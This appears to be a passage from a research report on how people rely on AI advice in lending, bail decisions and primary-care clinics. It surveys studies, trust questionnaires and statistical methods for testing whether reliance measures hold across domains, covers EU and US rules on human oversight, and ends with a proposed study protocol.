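In this case the extra reliance helped, because each source was right about seven of the ten loans. Yang and colleagues report that payoffs were 45% higher when the banker was involved. They calculated this on a logarithmic scale, which gives near-total losses very heavy weight, so customers did not necessarily earn 45% more euros on average. They warn that customers could be worse off if the same persuasion led them to follow unreliable advice.

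The customers' records contain all four entries of the decision trace, so researchers could calculate all seven measures from them. Yang and colleagues chose agreement as their main measure. RSR would be less reliable because the advice was wrong on only three loans in each group.

The experiment also shows that reliance can occur twice in one decision. The banker may follow the AI's mistake, and the customer may then follow the banker's. A customer who rejects the advice is not harmed by the banker's mistake, but an AI-harm rate for the bankers would count a harm whether or not the customer followed it.

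### A risk score shown to a judge

When a study has no record of what a person decided before seeing the AI's advice, random assignment can partly make up for it. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, tested a pretrial risk score with a judge in Dane County, Wisconsin. The score, called the Public Safety Assessment, uses a person's age and criminal history to estimate the risk that they will miss a court date or commit a new crime. Court staff calculated it for every case but showed it to the judge only if the case number ended in an even digit. The other cases show what the judge decided, on average, without the score.

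The first year's data cover about 1,890 people. The percentages below come from the published counts.

| | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Released on a signed promise to return | 74.8% | 74.4% |
| Cash bond under $1,000 | 14.0% | 13.7% |
| Cash bond of $1,000 or more | 11.2% | 11.9% |
| Failed to appear in court | 29.3% | 29.7% |
| New criminal activity | 28.0% | 27.3% |
| New violent criminal activity | 5.2% | 6.3% |

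The score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what defendants did afterwards. Yet the judge was harsher towards people with higher scores whether or not the judge saw the score. The judge and the software apparently used similar facts, such as previous convictions. Someone who studied only the cases in which the judge saw the score would have found substantial agreement and could have mistaken it for reliance.

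A comparison of averages can miss changes in opposite directions because they cancel out. Imai and colleagues found tentative evidence that the score made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards men whom it classed as risky. If the score corrected 50 of the judge's decisions and made 50 others wrong, the averages might not change, but RAIR and the AI-harm rate would both reflect these changes.

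The judge was not necessarily wrong to ignore the score. According to Imai and colleagues, its recommendations may be too severe unless a new crime is much worse than an unnecessary detention. The trial involved only one judge, so it is weak evidence of how other judges would respond.

### Prediction and recommendation in Kentucky

Software can tell a judge how risky a defendant is without recommending what to do. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes a study in which the economist Alex Albright separated the effect of a recommendation from the effect of a risk score. Judges in Kentucky already saw whether a defendant's score meant low, moderate or high risk. In June 2011, a new law recommended that they set no money bail for low- or moderate-risk defendants. The score stayed the same, so the judges learned nothing new about any defendant.

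Before the law, 90% of cases had a low or moderate score, but judges waived money bail in only 32% of these. If the recommendation had already existed, judges would have overridden it in the other 68%. To find the law's effect, Albright compared defendants who scored 13, the highest moderate score, with those who scored 14, the lowest high score. Lenient decisions rose by 50% for defendants who scored 13 and did not change for those who scored 14.

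Albright's explanation is that the law let judges who released a defendant share the blame for a bad outcome with the legislature. Judges otherwise have a reason to be harsh, because only a lenient decision can turn into a visible mistake. McKay notes that lenders, and health workers who decide whether to hospitalise someone, are in the same position.

The Kentucky case is field evidence that people can follow software more often without believing it more. The rate at which judges agreed with the software would have risen, although neither the score's accuracy nor the judges' information about risk had changed. Laboratory experiments on pretrial release and lending that showed participants only a risk estimate may therefore not predict how professionals respond to an official recommendation.

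The court records do not contain the judges' reasons, so the role of blame is inferred from the pattern of decisions. The recommendation was also backed by a legislature. A judge might give less weight to a recommendation that came only from a software company, and would have less protection from blame after following it.

### What accept-or-reject measures miss in medicine

A judge has to set bail or not, but a doctor can often take part of a piece of advice. *Over-Relying on Reliance* argues that measures based on acceptance and rejection fit clinical work badly, and describes four pitfalls:

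- *Reliance is not always all or nothing.* A doctor may adopt one part of a recommended treatment, or get an idea from advice that she rejects.
- *The AI may have an unrealistic role in the study.* Participants usually see its advice while they consider a case. In a hospital, it may arrive after the doctor has already entered an order, when it is no longer of use.
- *The AI's task may be only part of the doctor's goal.* A wrong diagnosis from the AI may prompt her to order a test that helps the patient, but a study that asks only for a diagnosis would record that the AI had misled her.
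- *The AI may be useful in ways nobody planned.* Doctors may use its explanations to justify a decision to colleagues or to talk to patients.

The paper recommends keeping measures of reliance where they suit the task, and testing systems within the clinician's wider work. It also warns that results may not carry over between AI roles, such as assistant, expert colleague or alert system, even when studies use similar measures. If so, a hospital's alert system may have more in common with a bank's fraud alerts than with diagnostic software in the same hospital.

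This position paper does not test its claims. Its fourth pitfall also creates a problem, because if any unexpected use counts as value, a hospital can nearly always find some benefit in a system that makes diagnoses worse. Researchers need to count the decisions that advice makes worse, whatever else they measure.

### A language-model assistant in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, uses a language-model assistant called AI Consult. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has less training than a doctor. The software checks each part of the patient's record, such as the diagnosis or the prescription, when the officer finishes it. A green mark means the software found no concerns, and a yellow mark means it has advice she can choose to read. She has to acknowledge a red alert before she can continue, but she still makes the decision.

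One clinical officer told Michigan Public (2026) that AI Consult had helped her catch an infant's heart defect that she would have missed on any other day. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis. RAIR counts corrections of this kind. Unlike the Chinese lender's system, AI Consult could in principle supply the data to calculate RAIR, because the officer records a decision before the alert appears.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without an AI decision support tool. Physicians who reviewed the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of those clinicians' patients said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other clinicians' patients, but the difference was not statistically significant.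 Most of the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI, whose GPT-4o model the tool uses.

The study also shows how design affects an override rate. During testing, the software raised too many red alerts about gaps in the patient's history, so Penda made it more lenient. A change like this would probably lower the override rate even if clinicians used the advice as before, because a smaller share of alerts would be trivial.

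Clinicians also appeared to learn from the tool. The share of visits in which their first entries triggered a red alert fell from 45% to 35% during the study. They may have become better clinicians, or learned to write notes that didn't trigger alerts. Either way, as in Green and Chen's 2019 experiment, their first decisions no longer showed what they would have done without the AI.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, June 2026) reports a later trial with 9,691 patients. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult. Its main measure of reliance was adherence, which could be partial. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts, rating both the advice and the officer's response. The table combines the counts in the published flow diagram.

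| Experts' view of the advice | Followed fully | Followed partly | Not followed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe and appropriate | 180 | 532 | 206 | 918 |
| Neutral | 6 | 25 | 9 | 40 |
| Unsafe or inappropriate | 9 | 16 | 17 | 42 |
| All | 195 | 573 | 232 | 1,000 |

These figures depend on how partial reliance is counted. The override rate is 23% if following part of the advice counts as accepting it (the broad definition) and 81% if it counts as rejecting it (the strict definition). Leaving out the neutral advice, accept-on-wrong is 60% on the broad definition and 21% on the strict one. The reliance slope is 0.18 on the broad definition, which suggests that the officers could tell good advice from bad to some extent, but −0.02 on the strict one, which suggests that they could not. Both slopes are imprecise because only 42 alerts contained bad advice.

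The review also covered only red alerts, so the table omits any case in which an officer made a mistake and the software showed a green mark. False reassurance of this kind may be one of the more likely ways for such a tool to do harm.

The experts considered only 28.4% of the officers' responses justified. Of the 716 unjustified responses, 487 followed the advice partially and 214 ignored it. The experts' judgments come closer to measuring appropriate reliance than adherence does, because they account for the quality of the advice. But they depend on what the experts could learn from the records. An officer may have skipped a recommended test because the patient could not afford it, and not recorded the reason.

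### Whether adherence tracked patient outcomes

Treatment failure within 14 days, the trial's main outcome, occurred in 2.2% of patients whose officer had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After Agweyu and colleagues adjusted for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the result was compatible with anything from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase. The adjustment could reverse the direction of the difference because the clinics contributed unevenly to the two groups. One clinic had 329 patients in the group with the tool and only 24 in the group without it.

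The tool improved what officers wrote. Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits were more likely to find the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the officer had the tool. NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026), a summary from a research centre whose staff took part in the trial, presents this as better decision-making. But the alerts respond to what is in the notes, so some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care. The trial found no clear improvement in the use of antibiotics or malaria drugs, or in the treatment of high blood pressure.

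Agweyu and colleagues report adherence and treatment failure separately, so the trial does not show whether patients did better when officers followed the advice. This would have been hard to determine from the alerts that the experts reviewed. At the overall failure rate, treatment would fail in about 22 of 1,000 patients, and in about one of the 42 for whom the advice was bad. A simple comparison of outcomes could also mislead, because officers may follow an alert more readily when a patient looks seriously ill.

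### Which measures each study allows

The table shows what researchers could calculate from the data each study collected. It leaves out Züger and colleagues, who studied roles and processes instead of individual decisions.

| Study | Agreement or override rate | Accept-on-wrong and reliance slope | Switch fraction | RAIR, RSR and AI-harm rate | Main measure used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, Chinese lender | Approved loans only | No | No | No | Profit compared with the AI's terms |
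| Yang and colleagues, savings-bank customers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Agreement with the advice |
| Imai and colleagues, Dane County | Yes | No, because detention hides some outcomes | No | No | Average decisions and outcomes with and without the score |
| Albright, Kentucky (described by McKay) | Yes, after the law | No, because detention hides some outcomes | No | No | Change in lenient decisions at the cut-off |
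| Agweyu and colleagues, Kenyan clinics | Red alerts only | Red alerts only | Red alerts only | Only if experts also rate the decision before the alert | Treatment failure, with adherence to red alerts reported separately |

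## What cross-domain validation would require

The four things that "generalise" can mean are different claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim about a measure | Evidence it needs | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers can compute it in both domains | Complete decision traces from both | Many cases have no first decision or no correct answer |
| It captures the same thing in both | For questionnaires, measurement invariance; for behaviour, the same change in conditions moves the score in both domains | The change moves the score in only one domain |
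| Its values are comparable | The same people, or linked groups, tested in both domains, and agreement on how much harm is acceptable | Equal scores go with different behaviour or different damage |
| It predicts outcomes or ranks systems | Several systems tested in each domain and followed to real outcomes | The measure and the outcomes rank the systems differently |

An experiment can test whether a behavioural score measures the same thing in two domains. Suppose physicians and loan officers both accept 30% of wrong advice and must justify every override in writing. Researchers then exempt a random half of each group from this rule. If the exempt officers accept only 15% of wrong advice while the exempt physicians still accept 30%, the equal scores had different causes.

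### Trust questionnaires

Questionnaires are the easiest measures to test across domains, because one person can answer the same questions about an AI that reads scans and an AI that assesses loans. Psychometricians usually model each answer as

answer = intercept + loading × trust + error

The loading is how much the answer changes when trust rises by one unit. The intercept is the answer to expect from someone whose trust is zero on the model's scale. *Trust in close relationships revisited*, a study of romantic partners, describes three levels of measurement invariance, each stricter than the one before:

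- *Configural invariance*: the questions form the same groups, or factors, in both settings.
- *Metric invariance*: the loadings are also equal, so each answer is related to trust in the same way in both settings.
- *Scalar invariance*: the intercepts are also equal, so people with equal trust give equal answers on average.

Researchers need scalar invariance before they compare average scores across domains. For a trust scale, this means that people with equal trust give the same answer to each question, on average, in every domain. The most widely used trust scale includes the statement "the system's action will have a harmful or injurious outcome". A person who trusts a medical app and a phone-plan assistant equally might agree with that statement more strongly for the medical app, because a wrong diagnosis does more harm than a bad phone plan.

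Jian, Bisantz and Drury published the 12-question scale in 2000. In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025) tested it with descriptions of a self-driving car, a phone-plan assistant and a medical diagnosis app, using 90 people for each. In all three cases, people who read about a system that performed well scored 1.6 to 1.9 standard deviations higher than people who read about one that performed badly. People with higher scores also had a stronger intention to follow the system's recommendations. The scale can therefore distinguish good systems from bad ones in several fields.

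These results do not make the scores comparable between fields. Average trust was 4.20 for the phone-plan assistant and 3.60 for the medical app, on a scale from 1 to 7. If four of the 12 questions scored two points lower for the medical app at the same level of trust, its average would be 0.67 lower, more than the observed gap of 0.60. McGrath and colleagues analysed each application separately in this study, so their analysis cannot rule this out.

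The scale also has a problem at the configural level. Its creators treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one dimension, but Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, tested it on 1,485 people and found that they formed two factors. Some researchers average all 12 answers and others report separate scores for trust and distrust, so two studies using the same questionnaire may report different quantities. Scharowski and colleagues also cite an estimate that researchers change the wording of the questionnaires they use in more than half of publications, and note that researchers rarely check a scale again after changing it.

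Tests of invariance usually compare groups of people instead of domains, and scalar invariance often does not hold. *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) reports that a scale of trust in AI had equal loadings across nationalities, but only some of the intercepts were equal. *Generative AI Use and Critical Thinking Dispositions in Higher Education* reports the same problem with several scales in Turkish-speaking and English-speaking samples, and advises caution in comparing the samples' averages. Gnambs et al. (2025) created a scale of attitudes to AI in work, healthcare and education. The invariance they report is across respondents' sex, age, education and employment status, not across the three domains.

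Research on robots offers a better template for a cross-domain test. *The positive–negative–competence (PNC) model of psychological responses to representations of robots* compared answers about two sets of robot examples and found scalar invariance. The researchers tested each level of invariance by forcing more of the model's parameters to be equal across the two sets and checking how much worse it fitted the answers. They accepted a change of up to 0.010 in the comparative fit index, which runs from 0 to 1, and set limits for two other indices. The same procedure would work with a scan reader and a credit model, although these may differ more than two sets of robots do.

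Some researchers write separate questionnaires for each field instead. Kopka, Majeed and colleagues (2026), in *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)*, developed one for health advice alone. Such a scale can cover things that matter only to patients, but its scores have no equivalent in lending. Even a scale with full invariance would measure an attitude, so researchers would still need to test measures of behavior.

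### Splitting a reliance score into its parts

Generalisability theory is a method for estimating how much of a score reflects the person and how much reflects the test. Psychologists developed it for assessments such as essay exams, where a mark depends on the student, the question and the examiner. To apply it to reliance, researchers would test the same people in several domains and divide the variance of their scores among people, domains, trials and combinations of these.

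Suppose researchers give people wrong advice in 20 trials in each domain and record whether they accept it. The variance between people is 0.01, so their long-run rates of accepting wrong advice have a standard deviation of ten percentage points. The person-by-domain variance is also 0.01, because some people are more easily misled about loans and others about scans. The variance per trial is 0.20, about what a yes-or-no result produces when people accept roughly 30% of wrong advice.

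Reliability is the share of the variance in people's average scores that comes from lasting differences between them. With *d* domains and 20 trials in each, it is

0.01 ÷ [0.01 + 0.01/*d* + 0.20/(20*d*)]

With one domain, this gives 0.01 ÷ 0.03, or 0.33. With four, it gives 0.01 ÷ 0.015, or 0.67.

| Design | Wrong-advice trials per person | Reliability across domains |
|---|---|---|
| One domain | 20 | 0.33 |
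| One domain | 80 | 0.44 |
| One domain | Unlimited | 0.50 |
| Four domains | 80 | 0.67 |

More trials in one domain cannot raise reliability above 0.50, because they do not show how the person behaves in other domains. An ordinary retest would not reveal this limit. If researchers gave the same people another 20 trials in the same domain, the two sets of scores would correlate at 0.67, but the correlation with scores from a different domain would be only 0.33. An employer who saw only the retest result might conclude that the test measures a stable trait.

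These figures describe how well a test ranks people. A regulator setting one limit for every sector needs the values themselves to carry over, so differences between domain averages also count as error. If those averages had a variance of 0.02, reliability for this purpose would be 0.20 with one domain and 0.50 with four. A measure can therefore be reliable enough to rank people but too unreliable for setting a common limit. Researchers would also need a fair number of domains, because two or three give a very imprecise estimate of the variance between domains.

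### Lee's transfer score

A simpler check is Lee's transfer score, the absolute difference between a metric's values on two tasks. He suggests using it across tasks, datasets and model versions, and updating users' training when the score is poor. But a score of zero does not mean people behaved the same way, because many metrics also depend on how accurate people are without the AI.

In a hypothetical example, two people are each right alone 70% of the time in domain A and 90% of the time in domain B. The first gives up a right answer for wrong advice 40% of the time in both domains. Her accept-on-wrong is 58% in A and 46% in B, so her transfer score is 0.12. The second gives up a right answer for wrong advice 40% of the time in A and 53% in B. His accept-on-wrong is 58% in both domains, so his transfer score is zero. He therefore counts as perfectly consistent by this measure, although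 only the first person gave up right answers at the same rate in both domains.

Chance also tends to raise the score, because an absolute difference cannot be negative. A person whose long-run rate of accepting wrong advice is 30% on both tasks would still have an average transfer score of about 0.12 if each task had 20 trials with wrong advice. Group averages, by contrast, can hide real changes. If half of the staff become more easily misled on the second task and the other half become less so, the group's transfer score may be zero even though nobody was consistent.

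The score is more useful for comparing two versions of a model on one task, since the users' own accuracy should be about the same for both. To compare domains, researchers would learn more from an equivalence test on RSR and RAIR. They would decide in advance how large a difference matters, such as ten percentage points, and claim that a measure carries over only if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that margin. This would prevent a small study with a wide interval from passing just because it failed to detect a difference.

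### Professionals who work in only one domain

To estimate how much people vary between domains, researchers need to test the same people in several of them, but specialists such as radiologists and loan officers usually work in only one. If researchers compare radiologists reading scans with loan officers assessing loans, a difference in scores could come from the people, the task or the workplace. Researchers can partly solve this problem in several ways.

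Researchers could give both groups a common anchor task, such as an unfamiliar puzzle with AI advice, in addition to their own work. Suppose loan officers accept wrong advice on loans ten percentage points more often than radiologists do on scans. If the gap is also ten points on the anchor task, it probably comes from the people. If there is no gap on the anchor task, the difference more likely comes from the work. This inference holds only if behaviour on the anchor task is related to behaviour at work. With the variances in the example above, two scores based on 20 trials each would correlate at only 0.33, so an adjustment based on the anchor would be rough. The task also takes up professionals' time without yielding any information about patients or borrowers.

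Researchers can also choose cases so that the AI's advice is wrong equally often in each domain, as Srinivasan and Thomason did with their science questions and medical diagnoses. This removes one cause of different scores, but people's own accuracy can still differ between domains, as it did in that experiment. Matching error rates also makes the AI less realistic. For example, a study might set accuracy to 85% in both domains when a hospital's software is right 95% of the time and a bank's 75%. Even with equal error rates, one AI may fail on cases that look suspicious and another on cases that look routine.

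Lay participants can take part in studies in every domain because they need no training in any of them. They are also cheap to recruit, which helps to explain why most of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used them. Researchers could use them to estimate how much the same person's reliance varies between loan applications and bail cases. But the results would show how the tasks differ for untrained people, which may not be how they differ for professionals.

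The problem is smaller when researchers want to rank systems instead of people. Designers can build the same kind of display for radiologists and loan officers, even though a radiologist cannot switch to lending. Researchers could test several displays with both groups and check whether the same one works best in each. Green and Chen did this with lay people in pretrial release and lending. Researchers could also study professionals who do several tasks within their own field, such as bank officers who handle both credit and fraud, or judges who decide both bail and sentences. Such studies would show how much reliance varies between tasks when the person and the employer stay the same.

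### Why rare errors are expensive

Accept-on-wrong and RSR use only cases with wrong advice, which are rare when the AI is accurate. If the AI is wrong in 5% of cases, researchers need about 2,000 cases to obtain 100 with wrong advice. RSR also requires the person's first answer to be right. If that happens 70% of the time and the person's errors are independent of the AI's, researchers need about 2,860 cases to obtain 100 usable ones.

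Even 100 trials per domain do not give a precise result. If people accept 30% of wrong advice, the margin of error is about nine percentage points for each domain and about 13 points for the difference between two domains. This assumes independent trials, such as one trial per person. Trials from the same person tend to resemble each other, so they provide less information.

Given the variances in the earlier example, researchers comparing two domains would need about 47 people in each, with 20 wrong-advice trials per person, for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of ten points. If the AI's advice is wrong in 5% of cases, each person would have to judge 400 cases to receive wrong advice 20 times. At three minutes per case, that is 20 hours of work for each radiologist or loan officer.

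Planting errors shortens the study. If researchers add wrong advice until the AI errs in 25% of cases, 20 wrong-advice trials require only 80 cases, or four hours. But people who see an AI fail this often may become more careful, which would make accept-on-wrong lower than in ordinary work. TechDispatch's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a report from the European Data Protection Supervisor, warns that operators grow less vigilant when a system rarely makes obvious mistakes. The planted errors may also be easier to spot than real ones.

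In airports and other places that screen bags, supervisors already plant test items at a low rate. TechDispatch describes Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and immediately tells screeners whether they caught them. A hospital could similarly insert wrong advice, provided the software revealed the error before anyone treated the patient. But the feedback would also train the staff, so their scores might not apply to a hospital without regular tests.

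Researchers could measure the effect of planting errors by giving most participants an AI with a 25% error rate and a smaller group one with the natural rate of 5%. If the two groups respond to wrong advice in the same way, researchers can safely use planted errors for that task. The smaller group would still need many cases, so this check would require more cases than planting alone but fewer than testing everyone at the natural rate.

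### Applying a result to another population

Transportability is the study of when researchers can validly adjust a result from one place to predict what will happen in another. Suppose a hospital tests a new display and finds that it lowers accept-on-wrong by 20 percentage points among novices and by five among experts. Half of its staff are novices, so the average reduction is 12.5 points. At a second hospital, only a fifth of the staff are novices. Reweighting the two results for that mix gives an expected reduction of eight points (0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 5).

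This prediction is valid only under certain conditions:

- The first hospital estimated the effect correctly for both novices and experts, for instance by assigning the display at random.
- The study included every kind of person and case that the second hospital has.
- The display has the same effect on novices in both hospitals, and the same effect on experts. Researchers therefore have to measure everything that differs between the hospitals and also changes the effect.
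- The display and the measure are the same in both places.

The conditions are plausible for two similar hospitals but much harder to meet for a hospital and a bank. The hospital study contains no loan applications, so researchers could reweight its results only by general features, such as experience, confidence or how clear the evidence is, and would have to assume that nothing else matters. Yet the Chinese lender's results changed after it altered how it evaluated its officers, and Kentucky's judges became more lenient when a law recommended leniency. Researchers would therefore also have to measure pay, rules and blame.

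Researchers can check these predictions, which makes them useful even when the assumptions are doubtful. In the invented domains, with an RSR of 60% from A and an unaided accuracy of 90% in B, the predicted accept-on-wrong in B is 46%, since 1 − 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.46. If a small trial in B found 46%, that would be some evidence that RSR had carried over. If it found 65%, something other than unaided accuracy would have to explain the difference.

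### Checking scores against outcomes

A measure can be reliable in several domains and still be a poor indicator of harm. To find out whether it predicts outcomes, researchers would have to compare it with deaths, defaults or unnecessary detentions across many sites or systems.

Validation would require comparing more than a few systems. With five, the measure and the outcomes would have to rank the systems in exactly the same order to reach statistical significance at the usual 5% level. With ten, a rank correlation of about 0.65 would be enough. Each site would also need enough patients or borrowers to estimate its outcomes reliably, and researchers would have to weight those outcomes by severity.

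Selective labels make this check harder in lending, but a bank can pay to reduce the problem. It could approve a small random sample of the applicants it would otherwise refuse and see who repays. If it approved 200 and 15% defaulted at a loss of $5,000 each, the experiment would cost $150,000, minus whatever the bank earned on the other loans. The bank would also have to consider the possible harm to borrowers who cannot afford their loans. A court could not ethically detain a random sample of defendants whom it would otherwise release. Where courts assign cases at random, researchers can instead compare judges, since a lenient judge releases some defendants whom a strict one would detain.

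### What current rules require

*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able "to remain aware of the possible tendency" to over-rely on its output. Oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context, so suitable arrangements may differ between domains.

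Article 14 does not require anyone to test whether oversight works, and it sets no limit on a measure such as accept-on-wrong. A provider might offer a warning about automation bias and an override button, but neither would show that a loan officer can recognise bad advice. Technical standards could add detail, but many are still in development.

The requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them. According to the law firm White & Case's summary, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, including those for the administration of justice. The National Law Review (2026) lists credit assessment among the uses with that date. For AI in products such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. The amendment also allows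 the Commission to limit the Act's application where a sector's own laws already contain equivalent requirements for AI.

Medical-device rules come closer to testing people. The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, requires manufacturers to reduce risks from errors in use. In the US, the Food and Drug Administration's 2016 guidance on human factors recommends tests with representative users when a mistake could cause serious harm. But these tests mainly assess whether people can operate a device safely, so a doctor who reads the display correctly and then follows a wrong recommendation might pass.

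US bank guidance focuses on the model. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other regulators issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which replaced guidance from 2011. It recommends comparing a model's output with real outcomes and considering further analysis before using a model for a new purpose. It also notes that a sound model can be risky if people misuse it. However, comparing a model's predictions with defaults does not show whether loan officers improve on those predictions or make them worse.

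The bank guidance is not binding, and regulators will not criticise a bank just for departing from it. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it excludes generative AI and AI agents. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), one of the regulators that issued the guidance, says in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the agencies plan to request information on how banks use AI. The bulletin also withdraws the OCC's 1997 guidance on credit scoring.

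Walter (2023), commenting on a draft of the AI Act in *Human Oversight Done Right*, proposes that the law also require tests of the people who oversee AI in every high-risk application. The tests would check whether people can judge the quality of the AI's advice and overrule it when necessary. If human oversight fails to prevent harm or makes it worse, Walter argues, the law should limit or prohibit that oversight. Walter also recommends testing whether feedback on past decisions helps people improve.

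In its simplest form, Walter's test would compare outcomes under human oversight with those the AI would have produced alone. This would show whether people make the AI's results worse, but it would miss cases where people decide better without the AI. The invented person in domain B is one such case, and she would pass. A legal test should therefore also include people working alone.

TechDispatch recommends regular external audits that include checking how much operators depend on the system. It cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed the system's recommendations in 95% of cases. To tell whether the officers relied on it too much, an auditor would also need the officers' own initial assessments and a way to find out which recommendations were wrong.

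### A minimum protocol

A study of two domains could be small enough to be practical and still avoid most of these problems. It would follow these steps:

1. *State the claim.* Before collecting data, the researchers say which sense of "generalise" they are testing and how large a difference would refute it. Ten percentage points in RSR is one possible margin.
2. *Use two tasks in each domain.* Radiologists might read chest X-rays and knee scans, while loan officers assess personal and business loans. If the two medical tasks differ as much as medicine and lending do, the domain is probably not the reason for the difference.
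3. *Recruit professionals and give everyone an anchor task.* About 50 people per domain would be enough to detect a ten-point difference in accept-on-wrong under the variances assumed above. A pilot study should replace those invented figures with real ones.
4. *Include a group without AI.* First answers can change as people learn from the AI, as they did in Green and Chen's 2019 experiment. A separate group shows what professionals would decide if they had never seen its advice.
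5. *Record the whole decision trace.* Most participants use the two-stage protocol. Another group sees the advice from the start, so that researchers can check whether asking for a first answer changes the final decision.
6. *Control the AI's errors.* Each participant in the main groups receives about 20 pieces of wrong advice in 80 cases, with the same error rate in both domains. A smaller group works with the error rate of the real system.
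7. *Test the same two displays in both domains.* Researchers assign them at random and check which works better in each. This comparison needs more people. With 25 professionals per display in each domain, the study could reliably detect only a 19-point gap between a display's effect in medicine and its effect in lending. To detect a gap of ten points, it would need nearly 190 professionals per domain.
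8. *Publish the counts.* For each task, researchers report how many cases followed each of the eight possible traces, with the severity of the errors. Other people can then calculate whichever measure they need and apply their own weights.
9. *Predict a new case.* The researchers use their results to predict scores in a third domain, publish the prediction, and then run a small trial there. Where the systems are already in use, they also follow the decisions until the outcomes are known.
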